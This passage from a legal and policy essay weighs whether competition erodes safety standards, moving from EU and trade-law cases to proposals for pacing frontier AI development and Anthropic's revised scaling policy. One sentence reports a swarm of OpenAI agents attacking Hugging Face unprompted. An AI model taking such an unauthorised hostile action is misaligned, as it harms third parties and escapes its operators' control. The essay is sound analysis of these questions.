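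Nine years later the Court was much stricter. In 1998 the EU had banned almost all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies, and Germany, which had opposed the ban, asked the Court to annul it. The treaty did not allow the EU to harmonise national laws simply to protect health, so the ban's defenders had to show that it helped the internal market. Their position was the reverse of a Californian legislator's, because they had to base their case on competition even though most people thought the directive was about smoking.

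In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called Tobacco Advertising, the European Court of Justice annulled the whole tobacco advertising directive. The case note *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007) describes this as the first time the Court had annulled a directive for exceeding the power to harmonise national laws. The Court said the distortion of competition had to be appreciable and the directive had to help remove it. National laws constantly differ, and most differences affect some firm's ability to compete, so a power to remove even the smallest distortion would have been practically unlimited. The British government objected that no specific criterion could separate appreciable distortions from the rest. The Court gave no figure, but it explained how it regarded several kinds of advantage.

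Advertising agencies in states with few restrictions on tobacco advertising had more tobacco work, which gave them economies of scale and higher profits. The Court called the effects on competition "remote and indirect" and contrasted them with the differences in production costs that had led to the pigment rules. Suppose one country requires waste treatment that costs €200 per tonne of pigment, and the country next door doesn't. A factory next door can charge every buyer €200 less per tonne and earn the same profit as its rival. An agency with a cigarette client may also be richer than a foreign agency without one. But this helps it win a car maker's campaign only if it spends the extra profit on lower fees or better work and the two agencies compete for the same clients, which Germany had argued they hardly ever did.

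The Court did find an appreciable distortion in sponsorship. Some states banned it and others allowed it, and certain sports events had moved as a result, with serious consequences for the businesses connected with them. But that distortion could justify banning only some forms of sponsorship, and the directive also covered posters, parasols and ashtrays, where the Court found no comparable problem.

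The Commission had also pointed out that cigarette makers in strict states could win customers only by cutting prices. The Court didn't regard this as a distortion at all, because the restriction applied to every firm selling in those states. The directive would have extended that restriction to the rest of the EU.

The judges said that health could be a decisive factor in the EU legislature's choices, provided that the law also genuinely improved the market. A safety standard can therefore rest on Article 114 even if its supporters care mostly about safety.

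### Whether later cases relaxed the test

The EU replaced the directive in 2003 with a narrower one that covered press, radio and online advertising, and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany challenged that too and lost in 2006. The Court explained that a law which removes obstacles to trade doesn't also have to remove appreciable distortions of competition. This makes the strict test much less important for product safety. If France requires a guard on a machine and Germany does not, a German manufacturer can't sell the unguarded machine in France, and the EU can act on that obstacle without measuring any firm's advantage.

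*Vodafone* (C-58/08), decided in 2010, concerned an EU regulation that capped what operators charged one another and their customers for mobile calls made abroad. Several operators argued that Article 114 did not allow this. The Court upheld the caps because customers were angry about high prices and member states were likely to respond with their own price controls. It thought states could significantly distort competition if they cut retail prices in different ways while the charges between operators stayed high.

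The Court kept the requirement of a significant distortion and repeated that differences between national laws are not enough. But it accepted a prediction about laws that states had yet to pass, supported by the Commission's own assessment of the market. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill argued in 2011 that the case law had become a "drafting guide", because officials could learn from it which justifications to write into a law's preamble. That description seems fair, since the test's wording has barely changed but the EU has found it much easier to pass. It is still harder to pass than the American test, because the EU has to explain how the distortion would arise.

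### Wages on German building sites

EU law gives firms the right to provide services in other member states. A member state that acts alone to restrict this right must show that the restriction serves an overriding public interest and goes no further than necessary. Protecting domestic firms from foreign competition doesn't count as such an interest, much as it doesn't entitle an American state to keep out another state's milk.

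Germany's rules on builders' pay were a borderline case. They made a main contractor guarantee that its subcontractors' workers received the industry's minimum wage. In 2000 a Portuguese bricklayer, José Filipe Pereira Félix, worked on a site in Berlin for a Portuguese subcontractor that he said had not paid him in full. He sued both his employer and the German main contractor, Wolff & Müller. The main contractor argued that the guarantee discouraged German builders from hiring foreign subcontractors and so restricted the freedom to provide services.

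In *Wolff & Müller* (C-60/03), decided in 2004, the Court of Justice said that preventing unfair competition by firms that pay less than the minimum wage could justify a restriction. It saw no necessary contradiction between fair competition and protecting workers. The guarantee that German law required from the main contractor could benefit workers directly by giving them a second party to sue, usually one with more money. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the law actually protected workers without going further than necessary. It did not require evidence that any law-abiding builder had lost a contract.

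The undercutting was better documented in *Rüffert* (C-346/06), but the government lost. The state of Lower Saxony had hired a company to work on a new prison near Göttingen, on condition that everyone on the site received the wages set by a local collective agreement. German authorities accused a manager at a Polish subcontractor of paying 53 workers less than half the minimum wage. Lower Saxony cancelled the contract and demanded a penalty of about €85,000. In 2008 the Court held that EU law did not allow the wage condition.

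The Court decided the case mainly on which employers the wage condition covered, and the size of the Polish firm's advantage mattered little. An EU directive on workers sent temporarily to another country allowed the host state to impose minimum pay set by law or by a collective agreement that bound the whole industry. The Lower Saxony agreement was not law and did not bind the whole industry, and its wages were higher than the industry-wide minimum. The condition also applied only to public contracts, and the Court saw no reason why a bricklayer should need the higher wage to build a prison if he didn't need it to build a private office. In *Wolff & Müller*, by contrast, the guarantee helped enforce a minimum that every building firm already had to pay.

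In *RegioPost* (C-115/14, 2015), the Court accepted another German state's minimum wage for public contracts. The state's legislature had set the rate itself, and the rate applied to all public contracts there. So a wage rule doesn't always have to cover private work, but the Court has been more willing to accept a clear legal minimum than a private agreement that a public authority imposes on some bidders.

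Two years before *Rüffert*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a similar condition in its *Order of 11 July 2006, 1 BvL 4/00* (2006). Berlin required companies bidding for public building contracts to pay the wages in the local collective agreements. A lower court believed this was unconstitutional and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

1. **Did the rule interfere with a constitutional freedom?** It did not force companies to join the employers' association that had negotiated the wages, so it left their freedom of association alone. But it did restrict their freedom to carry on an occupation, because agreeing on pay with workers and subcontractors is central to running a business.
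2. **Did Berlin have a legitimate aim?** It wanted to stop firms from driving out better-paying rivals through lower wages. This would protect jobs at those rivals and reduce the strain on unemployment insurance and other social security.
3. **Could the rule help?** The court thought it could, and it allowed the legislature room to make its own predictions about the labour market.
4. **Was it necessary?** The judges found that it was, since they knew of no milder measure that would have worked as well.
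5. **Was the burden reasonable, given the importance of the aim?** A company accepted the condition only if it chose to bid. The condition covered only that contract and the hours employees spent on it. Against this limited burden, the court set the fight against unemployment and the financial stability of social security, both of which it considered particularly important.

Berlin did not have to produce figures for contracts that better-paying firms had lost. The ruling is close to the American approach in this respect, but an American court would normally have stopped after the third question.

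The German and European courts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that these laws covered only public contracts. The German court was asking how heavily the rule burdened companies, and found it easier to accept because it left them free elsewhere. The European court was asking whether the rule pursued its stated aim consistently, and to that court the limit suggested that the rule wasn't really about protecting workers. A government that narrows a safety standard to reduce the burden on companies may therefore strengthen the objection that the standard doesn't consistently pursue its aim.

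Schulten and Pawicki report that a growing number of German states adopted such wage conditions after 2006, some well beyond the building industry, until the 2008 European judgment put the conditions' future in doubt. The BDA, the German employers' federation, says several states now require bidders only to pay the minimum wages that already apply to them. It also argues that a planned federal law imposing collectively agreed wages would still conflict with EU rules. Rüdiger Krause, a law professor who advised the German parliament on the plan, relied on the 2006 ruling to argue that the law would not push companies into employers' associations.

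### Guatemala's unenforced court orders

The most detailed examination of competitive advantage comes from a dispute about trade unions. Guatemala belongs to CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries. Each member promised that it would not persistently fail to enforce its own labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". The main American union federation and several Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was breaking this promise. The US government asked for an arbitration panel in 2011, and the panel ruled in 2017.

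The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) found that employers at eight workplaces had unlawfully dismissed workers who were trying to organise. Guatemalan courts had ordered the employers to reinstate and compensate the workers but had not enforced the orders. These failures affected 74 workers and in some cases lasted for years, but the United States still had to prove that they affected trade.

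Guatemala argued that this meant a change in prices or in the amount of trade. The panel disagreed, because a company that saves money by breaking the law may keep it as profit, and a change in exchange rates or material costs can hide a price cut. It also described a case resembling a race to the bottom, in which firms in other countries respond to a lawbreaking rival by cutting their own wages and may keep their market share. Trade figures would then look normal even though the lawbreaking had lowered wages abroad.

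The United States wanted a much easier test, under which almost any saving in labour costs at an exporting company would count. The panel rejected that as well, because it would have covered nearly every violation by a firm that trades. It instead required a failure that "confers some competitive advantage" on an employer engaged in trade between the member countries.

To apply this definition, the panel first asked whether the company exported to another member country in a competitive market or competed with imports from one. It then asked how the failure to enforce the law had affected the company, and whether the effect was enough to give it some advantage. The company could be small, and the government need not have intended to help it. The United States did not need the company's accounts or an exact figure for its savings, but an effect could be too small, too brief or too local to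 count. The size of the Bracknell roofer's business would not have ruled it out, but he had no foreign competitors.

Four of the eight employers, ITM, NEPORSA, ODIVESA and RTM, loaded and unloaded ships at the port of Quetzal. They didn't compete with foreign ports, so the United States argued that their lower labour costs helped the Guatemalan exporters who used the port. It showed that the port handled about a fifth of Central America's seaborne trade in 2012 and that five clothing manufacturers had shipped $44 million of goods through it to the United States. Witnesses said NEPORSA's workers commonly loaded bananas bound for the United States, but no similar evidence covered the other three. Nobody showed how much loading added to an exporter's costs, or that the four companies had passed on any savings. The four worked under contract to a quasi-governmental body that ran the port, so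 the panel could not assume that competition had forced them to lower their fees.

US customs records showed that three clothing makers, Avandia, Fribo and Alianza, each exported goods worth millions of dollars. All three had avoided paying fines and back wages, but the United States did not estimate the amounts or each firm's total wage bill. Keeping $20,000 owed to dismissed workers, for example, could matter to a workshop with a payroll of $100,000 but would hardly help one with a payroll of $5 million. The panel had neither figure, so it turned to a less direct benefit, the costs an employer avoids if its workers can't form a union.

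The panel found enough evidence that Avandia had gained a competitive advantage. In November 2006, the company dismissed the nine workers who made up the new union's entire provisional committee, after they had tried to start collective bargaining. Eight days later a court ordered their return, but after nine months only two were back, in lesser jobs. The panel had no testimony about how this affected the other employees, but it inferred that the dismissals had wrecked the attempt to organise and freed Avandia from the risk of a union for a substantial time, and that this gave the company some competitive advantage.

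The panel would not draw the same inference about Fribo, which had unlawfully dismissed 15 union members. The workers returned just over three months after a court ordered their reinstatement, and the company closed a month later. Seven never received their back pay. Nothing showed that any of the 15 were union leaders. The United States said 33 workers had lost their jobs at Alianza but could prove only one case. The panel said it needed evidence from the workers or the union about the effect on organising.

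The last employer, Solesa, ran a rubber plantation. A worker said it produced rubber for export, but there was no proof that it sold any to another CAFTA-DR country. The evidence covered only two dismissed workers, neither shown to be a union leader. Again, there was no figure for the money saved.

The United States also argued that when one company gets away with breaking the law, others in the industry will lower their labour costs to compete. The panel accepted that this could happen, and said that enforcement failures that were frequent and well known enough might together affect trade even if no single one did. But the United States offered no evidence that other clothing or rubber companies knew about these cases.

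The claim failed because the treaty required the same conduct to form a persistent pattern and to create a trade advantage. The panel was willing to assume that the eight failures together formed a pattern, but it had found a trade advantage in only one of them, at Avandia, and that failure was not a pattern by itself. A second claim, about poor workplace inspections, failed because the United States had not proved enough cases.

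In the International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* (2018), three labour-law specialists argued that the panel had reached the wrong result. The Forum campaigns for workers' rights, but the criticism has some merit. Workers who have just seen colleagues dismissed may be afraid to testify, and neither the United States nor the panel could force the companies to disclose their accounts. But the panel asked for fairly ordinary evidence. An organiser's account of what happened at Fribo, or a rough estimate of its payroll, might have changed the finding on that company. The panel defined competitive advantage generously, and the United States lost mainly because it treated the advantage as obvious.

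Under the agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020, a panel must presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. A complaint like the one against Guatemala would be much easier to win under that rule.

### Korea's labour law

The European Union avoided the problem in a complaint against South Korea. Their trade agreement contains an enforcement promise that, much like the one in CAFTA-DR, covers only failures that affect trade. The EU relied instead on promises to respect the basic principles of the International Labour Organisation, such as freedom of association, and to keep working towards ratifying its fundamental conventions. The complaint concerned Korean laws that excluded some self-employed people from the definition of a worker and restricted union membership for people who had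 lost their jobs.

Korea replied that the agreement covered only labour issues related to trade, and that the EU had not linked these restrictions to any trade. In January 2021 a panel of three experts rejected this defence because the promises about basic labour rights, unlike the clause in the Guatemala case, did not require an effect on trade. The panel also thought that limiting such rights to workers in exporting industries would make little sense. The EU therefore won on several points without proving that any Korean company had gained an advantage. It lost on ratification, where the panel found Korea's progress slow but sufficient. Korea ratified three of the conventions later that year.

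The two panels were interpreting different promises, so the Korean ruling doesn't show that the Guatemalan one was wrong. It does show that a direct commitment to a standard makes a complaint easier to prove, because the complainant has to prove only that the other side fell below the standard. Preventing unfair advantage can still be a reason for signing the agreement, but the complainant doesn't have to prove that any occurred.

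### A pharmacist sues his competitor

In all these cases a government or the EU had to defend a rule or prove a breach. In some countries, a careful firm can also sue. *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) began when a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon and a rival pharmacist sued under Germany's law against unfair competition. The rival argued that customers entered health information when they ordered, and that the seller had not obtained the explicit consent that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

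The GDPR lets people sue a company that misuses their data, but does not mention the company's competitors. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that member states may let competitors sue as well. Personal data has become important to online competition, and such lawsuits can help protect customers by giving competitors a reason to enforce the rules. The Court also decided that an order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies can reveal health data even if the customer needs no prescription. In 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the competitor that had sued.

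A competitor who wants a German court to stop such a practice must show that the other firm broke a rule meant partly to govern how businesses behave in the market. The breach must also be capable of appreciably harming customers or other firms. The competitor does not have to prove it lost sales unless it wants damages, so its case is far easier to prove than the United States' case against Guatemala.

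This right is also the clearest legal recognition in Europe of the complaint that the other roofing company in Bracknell could have made. But it depends on an existing rule. If no law had required consent, the rival pharmacist could not have sued merely because asking for it was losing him customers. Competitors may also sue to harass one another, which Germany has tried to discourage. For example, a competitor who sends a warning letter about a data-protection breach can't recover the cost of the letter from a firm with fewer than 250 employees.

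The table sets out who carried the burden in each of the main cases and how much they had to show about competition.

| Case | Who had to make the case | What they had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanium Dioxide* (1991) | European Commission | Environmental costs that could appreciably distort competition if they differed between states | Won |
| Tobacco Advertising (2000) | EU legislature | An appreciable distortion, and a ban that helped remove it | Lost |
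| *Vodafone* (2010) | EU legislature | A likelihood that states would pass differing rules and significantly distort competition | Won |
| *Wolff & Müller* (2004) | Those defending Germany's wage guarantee | A real benefit to workers and a measure no stricter than necessary, without proof of lost trade | Accepted in principle and left to German judges |
| *Rüffert* (2008) | Lower Saxony | A wage set by law or by an agreement binding the whole industry | Lost |
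| Federal Constitutional Court (2006) | Berlin | An important aim and a suitable, necessary and reasonable rule, without figures for lost contracts | Won |
| CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel (2017) | United States | A persistent failure to enforce the law that gave trading employers some competitive advantage | Lost |
| EU–Korea panel (2021) | European Union | Korean laws or conduct that broke labour commitments, without proof of an effect on trade | Won in part |
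| *Lindenapotheke* (2024) | Rival pharmacist | A breach of a rule on market conduct that could appreciably harm customers or competitors, without proof of lost sales | Won |

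## Whether firms could agree on a standard without a law

The German pharmacist could sue his competitor only because a law already required consent. Where no law exists, competitors could try to agree on a rule themselves. Two builders might promise each other always to use scaffolds, and if both kept the promise, the state wouldn't need to compel them. The argument for a legal minimum therefore assumes that firms can't keep such an agreement or aren't allowed to make it.

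### Why promises between competitors break down

In the payoff example, each firm gained 22 by skipping safety, whatever the other did. If the two firms only promise to be careful, each still gains 22 by skipping safety and now also has a reason to hide it.

Firms are more likely to keep the promise if they compete year after year. Suppose the figures are annual, and B discovers after one year that A has been skipping and starts skipping too. A has gained 22, but it then earns 84 a year instead of 90, so it loses the gain in less than four years. If B takes three years to find out, A gains 66 and takes eleven years to lose it. The prospect of retaliation won't deter A if it expects to have won the whole market by then, as in the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. Retaliation also doesn't protect the pedestrian, because B punishes A by taking down B's own scaffolds.

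A financial penalty would be better. Each firm could leave a deposit with an outside auditor and lose the money if the auditor catches the firm skipping safety. Like a fine, the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from skipping even if the auditor misses some breaches. But a third firm that never signed the agreement has no deposit to lose, and it can take customers from the two that did.

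The auditor must also be able to see what the firms are doing. Anyone on the pavement can check for a scaffold, but a data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, makes this point with the 1963 nuclear test ban. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't.

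In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow, though some may simply have disagreed with the letter.

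### Carmakers and engineers

Even an agreement that holds may do little for people outside the industry, since the firms write its terms. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their agreement on smog controls. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to work together on the controls and share their patents without royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they had all accepted.

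According to the complaint, this delayed crankcase fume controls by a year in cars sold outside California. The carmakers had also tried to put off exhaust controls in California until their 1967 models, but they managed to fit them a year earlier after the state approved other suppliers' equipment.

If the allegations were true, the agreement did the opposite of what a safety standard does, because it let carmakers put off pollution controls without worrying that a rival would win customers or impress regulators with a cleaner car. The companies settled before trial later that year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. They admitted no wrongdoing, but the decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls.

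In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers tried to defend a different agreement on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could go to another engineer, but couldn't compare prices first. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper and more dangerous work, an argument close to the downward-pressure claim.

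The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the 1890 law against agreements in restraint of trade. In the justices' view, Congress had already chosen competition, and an exception for dangerous trades would amount to repealing the law. They therefore did not decide whether low bids lead to unsafe buildings.

The engineers' rule was easy to strike down because it restricted price quotes without requiring any safety checks. Two builders who agree to use scaffolds can still quote any price they like, but the Court's reasoning is a problem for them too if their only defence is that competition makes builders careless. Competitors who act together on that belief may be breaking the law, although Congress can act on it, as it did in the coal-mining law.

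### Amodei's plan for AI companies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Under his three-step plan, companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe.

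Under a proposal for embedded evaluators, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices and report incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement whatever its rivals did.

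One proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a checkpoint at which a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies might also limit the computing power they use or how far they let AI improve AI. Amodei accepted that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

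Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express lists four levels of ambition for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a complete pause.

The evaluators would supply the monitoring that the builders' promise lacked, but they would have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Both arrangements raise the same doubt as the garages that passed their customers' cars, though neither proves that an evaluator will be lenient.

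The plan includes no penalty for a company that stays out or leaves. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of an agreement among AI companies, seems to accept this weakness and would prefer a law. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he wrote that regulation is the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### What the companies agreed to

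Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said he agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to give outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Google DeepMind's chief executive also supported the plan within two days. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

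On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, says that under the accord each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify safety, submit to an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. The accord is 308 words long and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The article adds that every signatory already did the four things it lists in some form.

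The accord avoids the hardest antitrust problem because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it does little to prevent defection. Trump called it "morally binding", which is also true of the builders' promise. A company that hires a lenient auditor, or ignores a strict one, loses nothing under the accord except perhaps some reputation.

Companies can also slow down alone, though at their own expense. On 30 November, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

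A careful company that fears losing ground might well choose a shorter delay than it thinks the industry needs. Amodei gave another explanation, that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor. Either way, the company can change the length of the wait whenever it likes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, records that Anthropic had already abandoned earlier promises to slow or stop on its own.

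### When an agreement among developers is legal

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that the courts don't consider any justification for them. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead and Holland & Knight both think a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

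The antitrust risk depends on how the arrangement is set up. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, because the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements and the companies haven't made one. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

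The measures that would make a pause hold, such as notifying rivals, verifying that they have stopped and punishing those that haven't, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Builders who exchange deposits and inspection reports are more likely to keep their promise than builders who only shake hands, but they also give prosecutors much better evidence.

Four consumers tried to use the companies' public statements in this way on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs quote no internal documents and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. The lawsuit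 may fail, since agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a product. But a plaintiff who wins such a case can recover three times the loss, so a company's lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

Antitrust law can be read more favourably for standards that leave each company to decide what it builds and when. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing and sharing incident information among the useful kinds of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though only ones they had already released. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Such a scale doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. A federal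 law already protects many joint research ventures from per se treatment and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

A common standard can still be illegal if companies use it to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won the vote 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, from antitrust liability. It accepted that safety standards can help competition if the process keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. AI developers who wrote a standard that only their own kind of model could meet would face a similar complaint.

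The rule of reason is also an awkward test for measures that protect people who don't use the product. If customers buy more AI services because testing makes them trustworthy, that benefits competition. Preventing a cyberattack on someone who has never used the product is a better reason for testing, but it isn't obviously a benefit to competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders, but after the engineers' case, a company that relied on this would be taking a chance.

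### What the authorities have said

The two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They had not replaced them when they opened a public inquiry into new ones in 2026. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the withdrawal but was hostile to Amodei's request. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to keep out new competitors, though he said this was his personal opinion.

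Other officials were more encouraging about safety work, without offering an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had enough room for it and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He mentioned a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if properly designed. That statement would help companies that want to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't address whether they may agree to delay releasing their models.

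OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. In October, however, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if talks about safety are legal but an agreed slowdown may not be.

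### The same distinction in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. It mentions agreements that limit "technical development", so a pact to slow AI progress comes close to its wording. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

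In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under competition law over an agreement with Daimler about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The companies had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and discussions of the fluid's quality.

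An agreement to clean exhaust more thoroughly would have been easier to defend, but the companies would still have needed to meet the conditions for an exception. Huijts, a competition lawyer who examined Amodei's proposal under Article 101, concludes that AI companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and don't make it harder for competitors to enter or expand. He is more concerned about coordination that limits output or protects established firms.

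### Turning an industry's code into law

Felstead prefers a statute that would require frontier developers to stop when a model crosses a stated danger threshold. Companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The duty would also bind developers that refused to sign any agreement. According to the White House accord, its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The quickest way to do that would be to let the industry write the details.

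In 1933, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which allowed trade associations to draft "codes of fair competition". Once the President approved a code, it bound every firm in the trade. Breaking a code was a crime, and following one protected a firm from antitrust law. The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of breaking the code for New York's live poultry trade. That code set minimum wages and maximum hours and barred customers from picking out individual chickens.

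In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions. It held that the Schechters' business was too local for Congress to regulate, a view that later decisions such as *Darby* largely replaced. It also held that Congress had given away its power to make laws, since it had hardly said what a fair code should contain or achieve. The justices contrasted the codes with the FTC's procedure, which required a hearing and findings based on evidence.

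Industry can still help set the standard. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them under criteria that Congress had set. Congress could likewise let AI companies suggest which tests to require, so long as it said what the tests were for and a public agency made the decision. The agency would need to be able to tell a useful test from one that mainly suits the companies proposing it.

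## Evidence that frontier AI developers undercut one another on safety

The FTC had detailed evidence of lost trade before it acted against Keppel's candy boxes. There is much less public evidence that frontier AI developers undercut one another on safety. Developers say their rivals constrain them, and some have written rules that let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. There are also a few reported cuts in testing. The undercutting argument requires proof that competition caused those cuts, because a company can complain about its rivals without lowering its standards, or lower them for unrelated reasons.

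### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

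Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a version of the claim that competition pushes safety standards down, made by a company that would face that pressure. But Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction.

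In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, none of which was lost business. One was that the company was unsure how dangerous its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer with no competitors would have the same difficulty assessing risk.

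Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. Its example was security against the world's most capable hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that omits a safeguard because it can't build it isn't doing so to save money. Competition still matters, though less directly, because the old promise could have forced Anthropic to stop until the safeguard existed while its rivals kept going.

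Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company hadn't felt it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats the remark.

These statements are good evidence of how Anthropic explained its decision, but weaker evidence of its actual reasons. A company that drops a promise looks better if it can point to its rivals, and Anthropic wants governments to regulate those rivals. The statements also do not identify any customer who left for a less careful developer.

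Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar complaint for a different reason. It called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, the company wrote that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

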